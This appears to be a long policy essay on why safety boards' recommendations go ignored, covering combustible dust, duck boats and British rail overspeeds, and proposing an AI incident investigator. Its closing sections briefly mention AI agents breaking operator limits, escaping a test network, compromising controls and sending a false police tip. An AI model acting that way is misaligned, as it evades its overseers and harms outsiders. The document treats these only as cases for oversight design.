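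On 7 February 2008, fifteen months after the study, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killing 14 workers. According to Safety+Health's *'Entirely preventable'*, staff had quickly put out earlier small fires and explosions at the refinery. John Vorderbrueggen of the CSB said that "sometimes we take the wrong lesson from what happens and what doesn't happen," and thought these incidents had reassured people when they should have worried them.

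The CSB's chairman, John Bresland, told a Senate subcommittee that the need for a standard was more urgent than ever, according to ISHN. The House passed a bill that spring that would have required OSHA to write one, but the Senate did not.

OSHA opened a rulemaking in October 2009, under a new administration, but never published a proposed rule. It repeatedly postponed the next step, a review with small businesses, and in 2017 took the rule off its agenda, citing limited resources and other priorities. CSB (2018) counted five more dust investigations since its study, into explosions that killed 27 workers, 14 of them at Imperial Sugar, and injured 61.

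OSHA had better reasons for not issuing a dust standard than this record suggests. By law it must show that a hazard poses a significant risk and that the affected industries can carry out and afford the remedy. A dust standard would have covered bakeries, furniture makers, foundries and drug factories, whose powders differ in how easily they ignite. OSHA takes more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and staff working on one are not available for others. The agency expected its 2016 rule on silica, a mineral dust that causes lung disease, to prevent more than 600 deaths a year, while the CSB's study found fewer than five deaths a year from dust explosions and fires.

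But the CSB's figure was probably too low. Companies had no duty to report explosions to the board until 2020, so its researchers had to find past cases in other records. A reporting rule would have given both agencies a better estimate of the risk.

As of 2026, the United States still has no general industry standard for combustible dust. People still die in dust explosions, though it is not always clear that a standard would have saved them. In May 2026 a burning silo exploded at a lumber mill in Searsmont, Maine, killing two firefighters and the mill's co-owner. *Federal report says firefighting tactics at Maine lumber mill explosion aided the blast* (Whittle, 2026) covers the findings of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency. Water from the firefighters' hoses probably drew oxygen into the sealed silo and stirred its dust into an explosive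 cloud. The manufacturer had warned against using water, but the crews did not know what kind of silo it was. A dust standard might have required the mill to tell them, but it might not have covered firefighting at all.

Wood dust is also an obvious possible cause of the explosion that killed three people in July 2025 at Horizon Biofuels, a Nebraska plant that processed waste wood. The count excludes these deaths because the link to wood dust is only suspected.

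### Duck boats

A DUKW, or duck boat, is a Second World War military truck that can also travel on water. Tour companies added seats and a roof to many of them to carry passengers. The hull is open, sits low in the water, and has no watertight compartments, so it fills quickly once water comes over the side.

On 1 May 1999 one of these boats, the Miss Majestic, sank on Lake Hamilton in Arkansas, killing 13 of the 21 people aboard. Water had entered through a badly secured rubber seal around the driveshaft. The boat sank stern first less than a minute after its deck edge submerged, and the canopy trapped most of the passengers.

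NTSB's *Improving Vessel Survivability and Passenger Emergency Egress of DUKW Amphibious Passenger Vessels* (2019) reports that in February 2000, before the board had finished its investigation, it sent an urgent recommendation to 30 operators, manufacturers and refurbishers. It asked them to give their boats reserve buoyancy, meaning enough foam or sealed space to float upright even when flooded. Only one complied. Thirteen made other improvements, such as extra pumps and alarms, and two stopped operating the boats. Almost half never replied, although the board wrote to them again in 2000, 2002 and 2008.

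Since the industry had mostly refused to act voluntarily, the NTSB asked the Coast Guard in 2002 to require reserve buoyancy. Until the boats had it, the board wanted the Coast Guard to require owners to remove canopies or fit ones that passengers could escape through.

The Coast Guard rejected the buoyancy request that September. It said its rules did not require boats carrying fewer than 50 passengers on protected waters to survive flooding. It considered those rules, together with the duck boat guidance it had published in December 2000, enough to make duck boats as safe as other boats of their size. It agreed with the aim of the canopy request but thought the same guidance covered it. The NTSB replied that duck boats were different because driving on roads and repeatedly entering the water strained their hulls and loosened their seals. It added that the guidance was voluntary, whereas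 it had asked for a requirement. It judged the Coast Guard's response unacceptable and closed the buoyancy recommendation in May 2003 and the canopy recommendation in October 2007.

On 19 July 2018 the Stretch Duck 7 went out on Table Rock Lake near Branson, Missouri, after the National Weather Service had issued a severe thunderstorm warning. A gust reached 73 mph, and waves came over the bow. The boat sank about four minutes after the alarms for water in the hull sounded, and 17 of the 31 people aboard died. The canopy and a closed plastic curtain along one side obstructed their escape. Investigators counted 56 lifejackets, 41 still strapped to the canopy frame above the seats.

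The company's decision to go out in the storm was central to the accident. But the NTSB also found that the Coast Guard had contributed to the sinking by failing to require reserve buoyancy, and to the deaths by failing to act effectively on canopies, according to MarineLink.

A criminal investigation held up the NTSB's work, and several key witnesses declined interviews. Rather than wait, the board issued two new recommendations in November 2019, one on buoyancy and one on canopies, for the two older types of duck boat with the least protection against flooding. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Responds to DUKW Boat Safety Issues* (2020) reported that by April 2020 the Coast Guard had recommended that operators remove the canopies. The Coast Guard had not yet made removal a rule.

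#### The difficulty with buoyancy

Foam was the easiest way of providing buoyancy, but Coast Guard engineers later calculated that the Stretch Duck 7 would have needed 426.4 cubic feet of it to stay afloat and had at most 271.6 cubic feet of space below the passenger deck. The rest of the foam would have filled about half the seating area. The National Academies' *Options for Improving the Safety of DUKW Type Amphibious Vessels* (2021) accepted this and concluded that internal foam alone was not a viable solution.

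British experience supports the objection. Britain required duck boats to have 110% reserve buoyancy, but operators could not meet the rule safely with foam below the deck. Some fitted foam to comply, but two boats in Liverpool sank in 2013, and on another boat, the Cleopatra, foam touched moving machinery and caught fire. When the MAIB filled one of the Liverpool boats with the required amount of foam, some of it had to go in the passenger cabin. The boat then stayed upright when flooded, although the test did not fully establish whether it would have done so with passengers climbing over the side.

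The National Academies committee thought other methods could work. Two inflatable tubes, each 26 feet long and about 30 inches across, would keep a boat like the Stretch Duck 7 afloat. But they would make it slower and harder to steer, and the crew would have to inflate them before each trip on the water, whereas the NTSB wanted protection that needed no action from the crew. Solid floats fixed to the sides would not need inflating but would make the boat wider on the road.

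None of this supports the Coast Guard's refusal in 2002 to require safer canopies. The foam study came after Branson, and in its 2002 letter the Coast Guard relied on existing rules and guidance, not on a claim that buoyancy was impossible.

#### The law of 2022

In December 2022 Congress ordered the Coast Guard to write rules for duck boats (text in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*). An earlier bill passed by the Senate, the *Duck Boat Safety Enhancement Act of 2020*, would have allowed, but not required, the Coast Guard to start a rulemaking on buoyancy after a feasibility study. The 2022 law requires a buoyancy rulemaking, though the Coast Guard can exempt a boat from the buoyancy requirement if it certifies to Congress that meeting it is impracticable. The operator must then tell passengers about the exemption on its website, at the ticket counter and on every ticket.

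The law also ordered interim measures within 180 days and let the Coast Guard skip the usual public consultation and cost analysis. The US Coast Guard (2023) issued them in *DUKW Amphibious Passenger Vessels* in September 2023, almost three months late. Operators had until 9 January 2024 either to remove the canopies and have passengers wear lifejackets on the water, or to install canopies that did not block escape. They also had to fit more pumps, alarms and underwater lights.

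By then the canopy rule applied to only 16 boats, owned by three companies. The NTSB's letters in 2000 had gone to 30 organisations, but these included manufacturers, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, most of the boats the rule was meant for had probably already left service.

The Coast Guard left buoyancy to a later rulemaking. The 2022 law gave it six months to start one but set no deadline for the final rule. In 2026 the canopy rules are binding, but buoyancy, the part of the NTSB's request that mattered most if a boat flooded, still depends on that separate rulemaking.

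### Why the regulators declined

All three regulators had the legal authority to act. The Coast Guard cited its own rules for small boats as a reason for refusing to change them, although it could have proposed an amendment. OSHA could have written a dust standard, but only after meeting a demanding legal test. An AI investigator might face a more basic obstacle, because there may be no regulator with the power to carry out its recommendations.

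Cost was the strongest objection, particularly for trains. The hazards killed few people in an average year, even though single accidents killed many.

| Hazard | Deaths | Period | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that train control would have prevented | almost 300 | 1969–2019 | about 6 |
| Combustible dust | 119 | 1980–2005 | 4.6 |
| Duck boat accidents on the water | 32 | 1999–2021 | 1.4 |

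The table does not rank the hazards, because the periods and methods of counting differ. It does show why a regulator and an accident board can disagree without either being careless. An investigator at Chatsworth was dealing with 25 preventable deaths from one afternoon, while an FRA economist had to weigh about six deaths a year against a system costing billions.

Cost explains much less about the duck boats. The Coast Guard did not mention cost in its 2002 letter, and removing a canopy must have been far cheaper than rebuilding a hull. The better explanation is that the Coast Guard compared duck boats with other small passenger boats and considered them equally safe. The NTSB thought the comparison itself was wrong.

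Industry opposition is hard to separate from cost, because companies supply many of the cost figures regulators use. Opposition clearly delayed train control after 2008, when the legal question was settled. It also mattered in the duck boat case, where most operators ignored or altered the original request. For the dust rule, the larger obstacle was probably the number of industries it would have covered.

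Rulemaking takes staff as well as time, and OSHA's decision to withdraw the dust standard is easier to defend when considered alongside the silica rule. But limited staff cannot fully explain twenty years without a standard, especially after a seven-year rulemaking that did not produce even a proposal. For the duck boats, Congress removed much of the rulemaking burden by allowing the Coast Guard to issue interim rules without the usual steps, an exemption that a regulator cannot give itself just because it wants to act quickly.

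### What the investigators could have changed

The NTSB could have separated its cheap request on duck boats, to remove canopies, more clearly from its expensive one, to add buoyancy. In 2002 it made canopy removal the first item in a seven-part recommendation that also covered pumps, alarms and inspections, and presented the package as a temporary substitute for added buoyancy. In 2019 it made a separate recommendation on canopies, limited to the riskiest boats, and the Coast Guard agreed within months. The 17 deaths at Branson may have influenced the Coast Guard more than the wording did, but a narrower request in 2002 would have had no downside for the NTSB, and refusing it would have been harder to justify.

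The NTSB could also have tested whether its buoyancy proposal would work. The one operator that satisfied the original request had a different type of boat, with an aluminium hull and foam-filled compartments. Engineers could have done the calculation for the wartime hulls in 2000, and the result would have shown the board that it needed to ask for external floats or for operators to retire those boats. Instead, the two agencies argued over whether existing guidance was sufficient and left the engineering question until after the second sinking.

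The CSB could have first asked for a dust rule covering only a few high-risk industries, modeled on the 1987 grain rule. That might have reduced the number of businesses and materials OSHA had to study. But it would have left some workers without protection, and nobody can know whether OSHA would have finished the smaller rule.

By 1997 the NTSB had narrowed its train control request to the FRA from the whole network to lines that carried passengers. It could perhaps have pushed harder for simpler devices on the most dangerous stretches while the newer technology matured. But those devices would not have prevented every accident on its list, and railways that installed them might have argued that they had done enough.

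Better recommendations could not have secured the votes in Congress. A law followed Chatsworth within five weeks, partly because a rail safety bill was already well advanced, while the law after Branson took more than four years. The Imperial Sugar explosion killed almost as many people as the Branson sinking, but Congress did not require a dust standard. The differences may be partly due to who died, since the victims at the refinery were workers and those on the trains and boats were mostly members of the public, but three cases cannot establish that.

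The boards also could not make the FRA's estimated benefits exceed its estimated costs. Congress decided that preventing train collisions was worth more than the FRA's method of valuing safety implied, a political decision that an unelected board is poorly placed to make.

An AI incident investigator would find it even harder to compare costs and benefits, because most AI incidents so far have killed nobody. If a regulator counted only past deaths and damage, a rule based on the Hugging Face breach would appear to have almost no benefit. The investigator should therefore publish estimates of what each major recommendation would cost and how much harm it might prevent, and state the uncertainty. Unlike the duck boat investigators, it could often rerun an incident with the proposed safeguard in place, as UK AISI did when it added an instruction not to attack, and check whether the safeguard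 worked before asking every developer to adopt it.

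## What a board can do when it is ignored, and what it cannot

For years, regulators resisted recommendations on train control, combustible dust and duck boats. A board whose recommendations are ignored cannot order or fine anyone. It can apply pressure only by publishing its views or choosing whom to address.

### Lists, repeats and hearings

A board with hundreds of open recommendations can publish a short list of the ones that matter most. The CSB calls its list the "Drivers of Critical Chemical Safety Change". *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2026) records that on 13 February 2026 the CSB's two remaining members voted to keep the list for another year and add contractor safety to it. On the same day the EPA announced that it wanted to weaken its own accident-prevention rules for chemical plants, so the list had evidently not persuaded the regulator. The NTSB has kept such a list for longer.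 It added train control in 1990, and Congress made it law in 2008, after the Chatsworth collision. The list may have helped Congress know what to require, but there is no sign that it made Congress act sooner.

After a new accident, a board can repeat recommendations that were ignored. In June 2026, after a derailment in North Dakota released hazardous materials, the NTSB repeated its recommendations to speed up the withdrawal of the DOT-111, an older type of tank car. The next month its chair, Jennifer Homendy, issued a statement on the recommendations still open eighteen months after the midair collision near Washington. It is too early to know whether either had an effect. In an older case, the Coast Guard rejected the NTSB's request on duck boat canopies in 2002 and accepted a new one in 2020, though the 17 deaths in between probably did more to persuade it than the repeated request.

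Testimony to legislators has worked when a bill was already moving. In 2008, the CSB's chairman told a Senate subcommittee that a dust standard was urgent. The House passed a bill, but the Senate did not. Legislators can also use a board's findings without a hearing. In a letter from Senator Booker's office opposing the EPA's 2026 proposal, senators cite the CSB's recommendations as part of the evidence for the rules the EPA wants to weaken.

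### Going around the regulator

A board can also send its recommendations to another organization. In February 2010 workers at Kleen Energy, a power plant under construction in Middletown, Connecticut, were clearing debris from new pipes by blowing natural gas through them. The gas ignited and six workers died. The CSB asked OSHA to ban the practice and asked the National Fire Protection Association to write a standard against it. The following year the association issued a standard that prohibits cleaning pipes with flammable gas. It could move quickly because, unlike OSHA, it did not have to prove to a court that the risk was significant and the remedy affordable.

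However, a private standard binds a company only if a state, a customer or an insurer insists on it. Companies can ignore a recommendation sent to them directly, as almost half of the 30 duck boat organisations did in 2000. Working through a standards body works best for a practice that is easy to describe and cheap to stop, especially if the companies already follow that body's other rules.

### Publishing a disagreement

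When the regulator is satisfied but RAIB's investigators are not, RAIB grades its concerns in its annual report. Red means nobody has acted on the recommendation, and blue means the action is inappropriate or insufficient. White means the recipient has taken substantial action but RAIB is still worried about the underlying risk.

The annual report for 2025 lists two concerns, both classed as white, from the Salisbury collision of 2021. One is about the automatic braking equipment that Network Rail decided not to reposition across the network. The other is about slippery rails, for which RAIB had asked for research into how well cleaning treatments work and how long they last. The researchers found that high-pressure water jets are the most effective treatment now in use, but found much less data on how long any treatment lasts. The regulator, the ORR, considered the research thorough. RAIB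 objected that railway planners still could not tell from it how often to clean the rails, or what a missed treatment would mean.

The ORR had already closed both recommendations. Oliver Stewart, who handles RAIB's recommendations there, wrote in his closing letter that the ORR would take no further action unless it learned that the information it had been given was inaccurate. He uses the same wording in other closing letters (Stewart, 2025). RAIB's complaint does not meet that condition, because RAIB accepts the information and disagrees about the risk that remains. The ORR still listed both recommendations as closed when RAIB published its concerns in June 2026. The grades take little effort and leave a record that a coroner or a later investigator can find, but they have not led the ORR to reopen either recommendation.

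### Six trains through the wrong junctions

Most British main-line signals show which route the train will take, and the driver has to remember the speed limit for that route. At Spital Junction, just north of Peterborough, the signal on the approach can hold a train back and then clear to green, while a separate indicator shows that the train is about to leave the main line. In 2022 and 2023 a driver responded to the green and accelerated as though the train were going straight on. RAIB's *Overspeed at Spital Junction, Peterborough* (2024) puts the speed of the 2022 train at about 76 mph, fast enough that some wheels probably lifted off the rails. The other speeds in the table come from that report and RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2026).

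| Date | Place | Speed | Limit | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2022 | Spital Junction | 76 mph | 30 mph | Minor injuries to passengers |
| 4 May 2023 | Spital Junction | 66 mph | 30 mph, then 25 | Minor injuries to passengers |
| 24 September 2024 | Manor Park, London | 45 mph | 25 mph | A passenger fell |
| 25 February 2025 | Grantham South Junction | 55 mph | 25 mph | Minor injuries to staff |
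| 26 September 2025 | Grantham South Junction | 56 mph | 25 mph | Luggage injured a passenger |
| 11 December 2025 | Cambridge Junction, near Hitchin | 56 mph | 25 mph | Several passengers fell from their seats |

RAIB published its report on the first incident in July 2023, two months after the second, so its recommendations came too late to prevent the repeat. But the industry already knew about the first incident. Grand Central, whose train overspeeded in 2023, had emailed its drivers about the 2022 incident, which involved another operator, Lumo. In May 2023, before publishing its report, RAIB issued urgent advice telling Network Rail and the train companies to control the risk at Spital immediately.

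The slower recommendations then went through the ORR. Stewart's early reply, in *Train overspeeding at Spital Junction, Peterborough on 17 April 2022*, rated the response to two of the first report's four recommendations, both for Network Rail, as insufficient. One recommendation from the second report asked Network Rail to work with the train companies on how they learn from incidents when several of them share the risk. According to the correspondence in Stewart (2025), *Train overspeeding at Spital Junction, Peterborough station on 4 May 2023*, Network Rail replied that it was "confused" about why it should lead, since it would depend on another organisation's timetable. In May 2025 the ORR passed the recommendation to RSSB, the standards body. RSSB offered to share lessons through a new online portal, but said its constitution does not allow it to put them into practice, which is the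 job of the companies that run the trains and tracks. The ORR closed the recommendation in August 2025, as RSSB had suggested.

A recommendation about risks that no single company owns had ended up with a body that cannot make any company act. The ORR said it would follow up in its routine contacts with Network Rail. RAIB could have graded this closure blue or white, but its annual report records no concern about it.

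After the first Grantham incident, RAIB decided against a full investigation because some of the Spital recommendations were still open and another inquiry was unlikely to produce new ones. It wrote to the ORR instead, and copied the letter to Network Rail, RSSB and LNER, the train's operator. RAIB's *Overspeeding incident at Grantham South Junction* summarises the letter, which questioned "relying completely on train drivers" at such junctions. Writing it was a sensible use of a small staff, and let RAIB tell the regulator that a familiar problem had spread. The ORR replied that it knew of the risk and was pressing the industry.

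In the same August letters, the ORR closed the recommendation that Lumo should review its route risks and driver training. Stewart (2025), in *Train overspeeding at Spital Junction, Peterborough on 17 April 2022*, lists what the company had done, including buying a simulator and hiring more driver managers. These were improvements, but they still relied on drivers. Lumo had suggested engineering changes to Network Rail in 2023, including a signal that would clear only to yellow, meaning that the driver should expect a more restrictive signal ahead. Seven weeks after the ORR's letters, another train overspeeded at Grantham, probably because an unauthorised person in the cab had distracted the driver. Another overspeeding incident followed at Cambridge Junction in December.

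That month the ORR called an urgent meeting of the whole industry. According to ORR (2026), track and train companies had made some progress by July 2026 on joint risk assessments for the most dangerous junctions, but there was "much more to do". Richard Hines, the ORR's chief inspector of railways, wrote more bluntly in *Chief Inspector’s review* that the causes were well understood, that progress had been too slow, and that the difficulty was "not one of knowledge, but of execution".

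RAIB had therefore won the argument but had not yet got the remedy. Its local warning may have worked, since its list shows no third overspeed at Spital. The later incidents happened at other junctions that depended on drivers in the same way. An earlier one had happened in 2015 at Fletton Junction, on the other side of Peterborough. ORR's *Overspeed at Fletton Junction, Peterborough on 11 September 2015* (2020) marks four recommendations from that case as implemented less than two years before the first Spital incident. Requests to fix one junction, or one company's training, tend to get done. A request to change how the railway controls speed at every such junction has no obvious owner and would be expensive to carry out, and it is harder to win while nobody has died. Andrew Hall, RAIB's chief inspector, has warned the industry against hoping that these incidents will always end harmlessly,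 and expects automatic train protection to take a very long time to cover the whole network.

### The CSB's letter to the EPA

The CSB faces a regulator that wants to undo rules the board supported. The EPA's Risk Management Program makes plants that hold dangerous chemicals plan to prevent accidental releases. The EPA tightened the program in 2017, but most of the changes never took effect. It loosened the program in 2019 and restored many of the stricter requirements in 2024. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would loosen it again. The agency argues that some requirements duplicate OSHA's and that no specific data show others prevent accidents. It estimates that the changes would save companies roughly $235 million to $242 million a year.

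The CSB's two members, Owens and Johnson (2026), sent their objections on 5 May 2026, calling the proposal "a significant step backwards". They wrote that OSHA's rules protect workers, while the EPA's also protect people who live near a plant. They also objected to the EPA's demand for data, arguing that repealing requirements before companies have fully adopted them removes any chance of measuring whether they work.

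Their best example is a Honeywell plant at Geismar, Louisiana. A release of toxic hydrogen fluoride killed a worker there in October 2021. In January 2023 a piece of equipment exploded and released more than 800 pounds of hydrogen fluoride and 1,600 pounds of chlorine. In June 2024 hydrogen fluoride seriously injured a contractor. Honeywell had audited the plant itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after one reportable release. Had it been in force earlier, an outsider would have done the 2023 audit and might have prevented the third accident, though an outsider might also have missed the fault. The EPA's preferred option is to drop outside audits. Its alternative, which would expire after ten years, would require one only after two releases in five years. Honeywell's first would then have come in 2026. The example shows how the trigger determines whether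 an audit comes before or after the next accident.

Owens and Johnson also defended a rule that lets some workers stop dangerous work. The EPA considers existing operating procedures sufficient, but at a Kuraray plant in Pasadena, Texas, the procedure was part of the problem. The CSB had found that an operator there had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove two physical barriers before opening a valve that would have sent escaping ethylene to a flare. The gas caught fire in the open air and injured several workers.

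The letter was the CSB's sixth set of comments on these rules since 2014, and the first five probably helped shape the version the EPA now wants to undo. So far the letter's visible effects have been outside the EPA. *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* (Tabuchi, 2026) gave it national coverage in the New York Times. A week after the CSB sent the letter, California's attorney general joined other states in opposing the proposal, though *Attorney General Bonta Strongly Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Rollback* (California Attorney General, 2026) does not credit the CSB. The EPA stopped taking comments on 11 May (Safety+Health, *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says*). It must answer significant comments before it finishes the rule, but it does not have to agree with them.

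The letter could still matter in court, because the ban on using the CSB's findings covers lawsuits for damages, not challenges to regulations. If the EPA goes ahead, opponents can argue that it dismissed evidence from the government's own accident investigators. The CSB could also turn to the states, as it has in California, where its comments on the state environmental agency's proposed rules are on the public record.

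Owens and Johnson wrote their letter as the last members of an agency that the president has repeatedly tried to close. A board inside the EPA could hardly have published it. Because their agency was independent, they were free to object in public, but they had no vote on the outcome.

### Which limits come from avoiding blame

Boards are easy to ignore mostly because they have no power to give orders. Their promise not to assign blame also weakens them, but a board could keep that promise and still have the power to give orders.

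A board cannot punish a company for causing an accident, because that would break its promise of a blame-free investigation. Punishing a company for ignoring a recommendation would not break that promise, since the refusal comes after the investigation and can be proved without anyone's testimony. British law already makes it a crime to refuse evidence to an MAIB inspector, and MAIB investigations are still blame-free. Lawmakers have not given boards a similar power over recommendations, and it might not help much. The ORR has enforcement powers, but it still described overspeeding as insufficiently controlled four years after the first Spital incident.

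The bar on using findings in lawsuits follows from the blame-free promise, but it removes some of the pressure on companies. If a company rejects a warning and then has the accident it was warned about, a jury hearing a claim for damages will not see the board's report. Legal action is still possible without a board's findings. Prosecutors convicted the Conception's captain without using the NTSB's conclusions, and California has sued OpenAI although no board exists to quote. A law could also protect the report and the interviews while letting courts see the company's reply to a recommendation, which contains no confidential testimony. Lawyers would then write more guarded replies, but the company would still have to defend a refusal.

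The absence of a named culprit matters less than it seems. Boards often name organisations. RAIB wrote that neither Network Rail nor the train companies had effectively controlled the risk at Spital, and the CSB's letter describes Honeywell's record accident by accident. These reports leave out a verdict on fault and usually the names of individual workers. An angry public might push harder if it had a person to blame. But at West, the announcement of an unidentified arsonist gave the government a reason to relax the rules, and the Spital recommendation got lost because too many organisations, all of them named, were responsible for it.

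The board also depends on organisations it may have criticised, which is a separate problem from blame. RAIB needs the ORR to pass on most of its recommendations, judge the replies and close the recommendations. The CSB needs the EPA to write the rules. Binding powers would remove the need for their goodwill, but a board without such powers can still reduce its dependence by writing to companies directly and grading the replies itself, as the NTSB does.

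### Should a board be able to give orders?

The argument for giving boards the power to issue binding orders is strongest where the danger is clear, the remedy is cheap and the regulator has no good reason to wait, as with duck boat canopies. An order to remove them in 2000 would have cost operators little and might have allowed some of the people trapped at Branson in 2018 to escape. A board's orders could also be more stable than a regulator's rules. The EPA has changed direction on chemical accidents with each change of administration since 2017, and board members serve fixed terms partly to protect them from such political changes. But presidents can now dismiss members early, so that stability is no longer guaranteed.

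The same boats provide the best argument against giving a board binding powers. The foam that would have met the NTSB's buoyancy request did not fit below the deck, and on one British boat it caught fire. Investigators know one accident extremely well but know much less about how a remedy will affect every other boat, factory or railway, and a mistaken recommendation does far less harm than a mistaken order. A board with binding powers could also have imposed train control, even though its estimated costs far exceeded its benefits.

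The power to issue orders would also change how boards investigate. A company facing an order would have a right to see the evidence, contest it and appeal, so boards could no longer accept likely causes that they could not prove in court. Transocean resisted the CSB for over three years over documents, and a company told to rebuild its plant would have far more reason to fight. Engineers who now help the NTSB under its party system would come with instructions from lawyers.

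If a board had ordered the foam, it would have had to investigate the fire that the foam caused. The Senate separated the CSB from the regulators to avoid that conflict of interest, and binding powers would recreate it inside the board. Binding powers would also weaken the American boards' claim that their members do not exercise the kind of executive power that lets a president dismiss them at will.

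On balance, a general power to give orders would do a board more harm than good, especially as recipients adopt most recommendations without being ordered to. A narrower power is easier to defend. If one specific activity is about to kill people, the board could order it stopped for a few days, until a regulator or a judge confirms or cancels the order. Where a competent regulator exists, it should hold even this power instead of the board.

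### Making refusal harder

There is a middle course between a request that anyone can ignore and an order. It has three parts:

1. The recipient must reply by a deadline and say what it will do.
2. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the board publishes them with its own assessment.
3. If the board still disagrees, the refusal triggers a formal next step. A regulator must open a rulemaking, or its head must explain the refusal to a legislative committee in public.

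The law already provides the first part and much of the second for some recipients. Federal departments must reply to the American boards with reasons, and anyone who receives an MAIB recommendation must reply. The third part is missing. In 2002 the Coast Guard gave the NTSB its reasons and the NTSB marked them unacceptable, but no further action was required for the next sixteen years.

A rulemaking would have helped there, because it would have required a buoyancy calculation and an estimate of what removing a canopy would cost. It was not enough for dust, where OSHA opened a rulemaking and then dropped it. A duty to open a rulemaking therefore needs a deadline for finishing it, either with a rule or with a published decision against one that a court can review. On train control, the regulator would probably have declined to issue a rule because of the cost, and given sound reasons. That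 case should go to the committee, since only legislators can decide to spend more than the regulator's cost-benefit analysis supports.

The trigger for a compulsory rulemaking has to be used rarely. The NTSB considers a federal agency's response unacceptable on 197 open recommendations, and a compulsory rulemaking for each would overwhelm those agencies. A board might be allowed to use the trigger two or three times a year, by a recorded vote. It would then have to choose which recommendations to use it on, and a priority list would carry a consequence that the present lists lack.

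A regulator determined to refuse a recommendation could still follow the required procedure without acting on it. The EPA is already holding a rulemaking on chemical accidents, but its proposals go against what the CSB wants. A hearing would do more in that case, because the head of the EPA would have to explain in person why Honeywell should go on auditing itself, though no law can make legislators care about the answer.

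### Where no regulator can act

Every method described so far assumes that some authority can eventually make the companies comply, but the United States may have no such authority for frontier AI. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue over past conduct, but neither job involves writing safety rules for how developers test their models.

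The duty to reply then has to fall on the developers, as it does on shipowners in Britain but not on companies that receive recommendations from the American boards. Publication might work better than it does on the railways, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their customers can easily keep track of which ones refuse. Governments are among those customers, and they could refuse to buy from a developer that had rejected a recommendation without good reason. They would not need a safety regulator's approval to do so.

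Publicity is weakest where a safeguard works only if everyone adopts it. A developer that slows down its testing while its rivals do not may lose ground, and it can say so in its reply. The Spital recommendation shows that when a request is addressed to a whole industry, each organisation can answer that another ought to lead. An AI investigator should therefore ask each developer separately for a specific action, even if the requests are identical.

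Without an agency to open a rulemaking, the board would have to take a refused recommendation straight to the legislature, which can be slow. Congress took more than four years to act after Branson, and developers replace their models within months. Standards bodies could fill part of the gap by writing down good practice, for example on cutting test machines off from the internet. A state that settled a lawsuit with a developer could make the standard part of the settlement, but that would bind only one company, and only after something had gone wrong.

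The lack of an AI regulator is therefore the best argument for giving an AI board binding powers, and it is stronger than any the rail, marine or chemical boards could make. But the objections still apply. Investigators who had studied one escape from one test network would be writing rules for systems they had never examined, and their own order might cause the next incident. Lawmakers would do better to give the power to an existing agency when they create the board, even if it covers only a few things, such as suspending a type of test. If they will not, the board should have at most the power to order a short emergency stop that lapses unless a judge extends it. Such a stop would not settle which safeguards every developer must adopt, and until somebody has the authority to decide that, the board's larger recommendations would depend on the companies' agreement.

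## A design for an AI investigator, tested on current proposals and a real breach

No country has run an accident investigation board for AI, so a specification for one has to draw on the record of other boards. The table lists ten decisions in the order that somebody drafting the law would face them. Each rule is inferred from what happened to the chemical, rail and marine boards, and another drafter could read the same record differently. The figures assume an American body with about 40 staff.

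| Decision | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers, testers and operators of AI agents report within 72 hours when an agent breaks the limits they set for it. The board must investigate if the agent attacked an outsider or caused serious harm, and may investigate anything else. | Railway companies report events they can see, without having to work out the cause first. |
| Evidence | People must answer questions. Companies must hand over records and let investigators run the model. They comply first and dispute the board's remit afterwards. | Transocean held up the CSB for more than three years by disputing its remit. |
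| Records | Companies keep test transcripts, logs and old model versions for two years, and longer if the board orders it. | Anthropic found a January incident only in August, in transcripts that a six-month rule would have let it delete. |
| Protections | Interviews, and reviews that a company writes for the board, stay confidential. Logs do not. Nobody can use the board's report in a suit for damages or penalties. | After the Conception fire, many people would not talk to safety investigators whom the press had linked to the criminal inquiry. |
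| Placement | An AI office within an existing accident board, outside any department that tests or regulates AI. | The NTSB's budget has grown while the White House has tried repeatedly to close the smaller CSB. |
| Funding | A separate budget line of up to $19 million a year, and a reserve for computing that carries over. | The MAIB overspent after raising a single fishing boat. |
| Appointments | Members serve until a successor arrives. The chief investigator can publish if there are too few members to vote. | The CSB could have no members after February 2027. |
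| Recipients | The board writes to each developer separately and asks for an action that outsiders can check. | After the Spital overspeeds, Network Rail and RSSB each replied that the job belonged to others. |
| Duty to respond | Every recipient, including companies, replies within 30 days. The board publishes the replies and grades them itself. | Almost half of the duck boat organisations never answered the NTSB. |
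| Escalation | Two or three times a year, the board can make a regulator open a rulemaking with a deadline, or make the head of the organisation that refused explain why to a legislative committee. | The Coast Guard refused the canopy request in 2002 and had to do nothing more until after the Branson sinking. |

### Setting the trigger

Three federal agencies have already written a definition close to the one in the table. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anybody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that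 fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' message board, and Anthropic the visa forms, without first deciding whether a model had been deceptive.

The guidance does not treat an event as a control incident if an adversary's instructions were the primary cause, as in prompt injection, where an outsider hides commands in text that the agent reads. This distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, but it would cause trouble if lawmakers copied it into a reporting rule. A company may not know in the first three days whether hidden text misled its agent. Companies should report both kinds of event and let investigators determine which kind occurred.

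A deadline that runs from discovery also does nothing to speed up discovery. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The report form should therefore record when the event happened as well as when the company noticed it, so that the board can see whose monitoring is slow.

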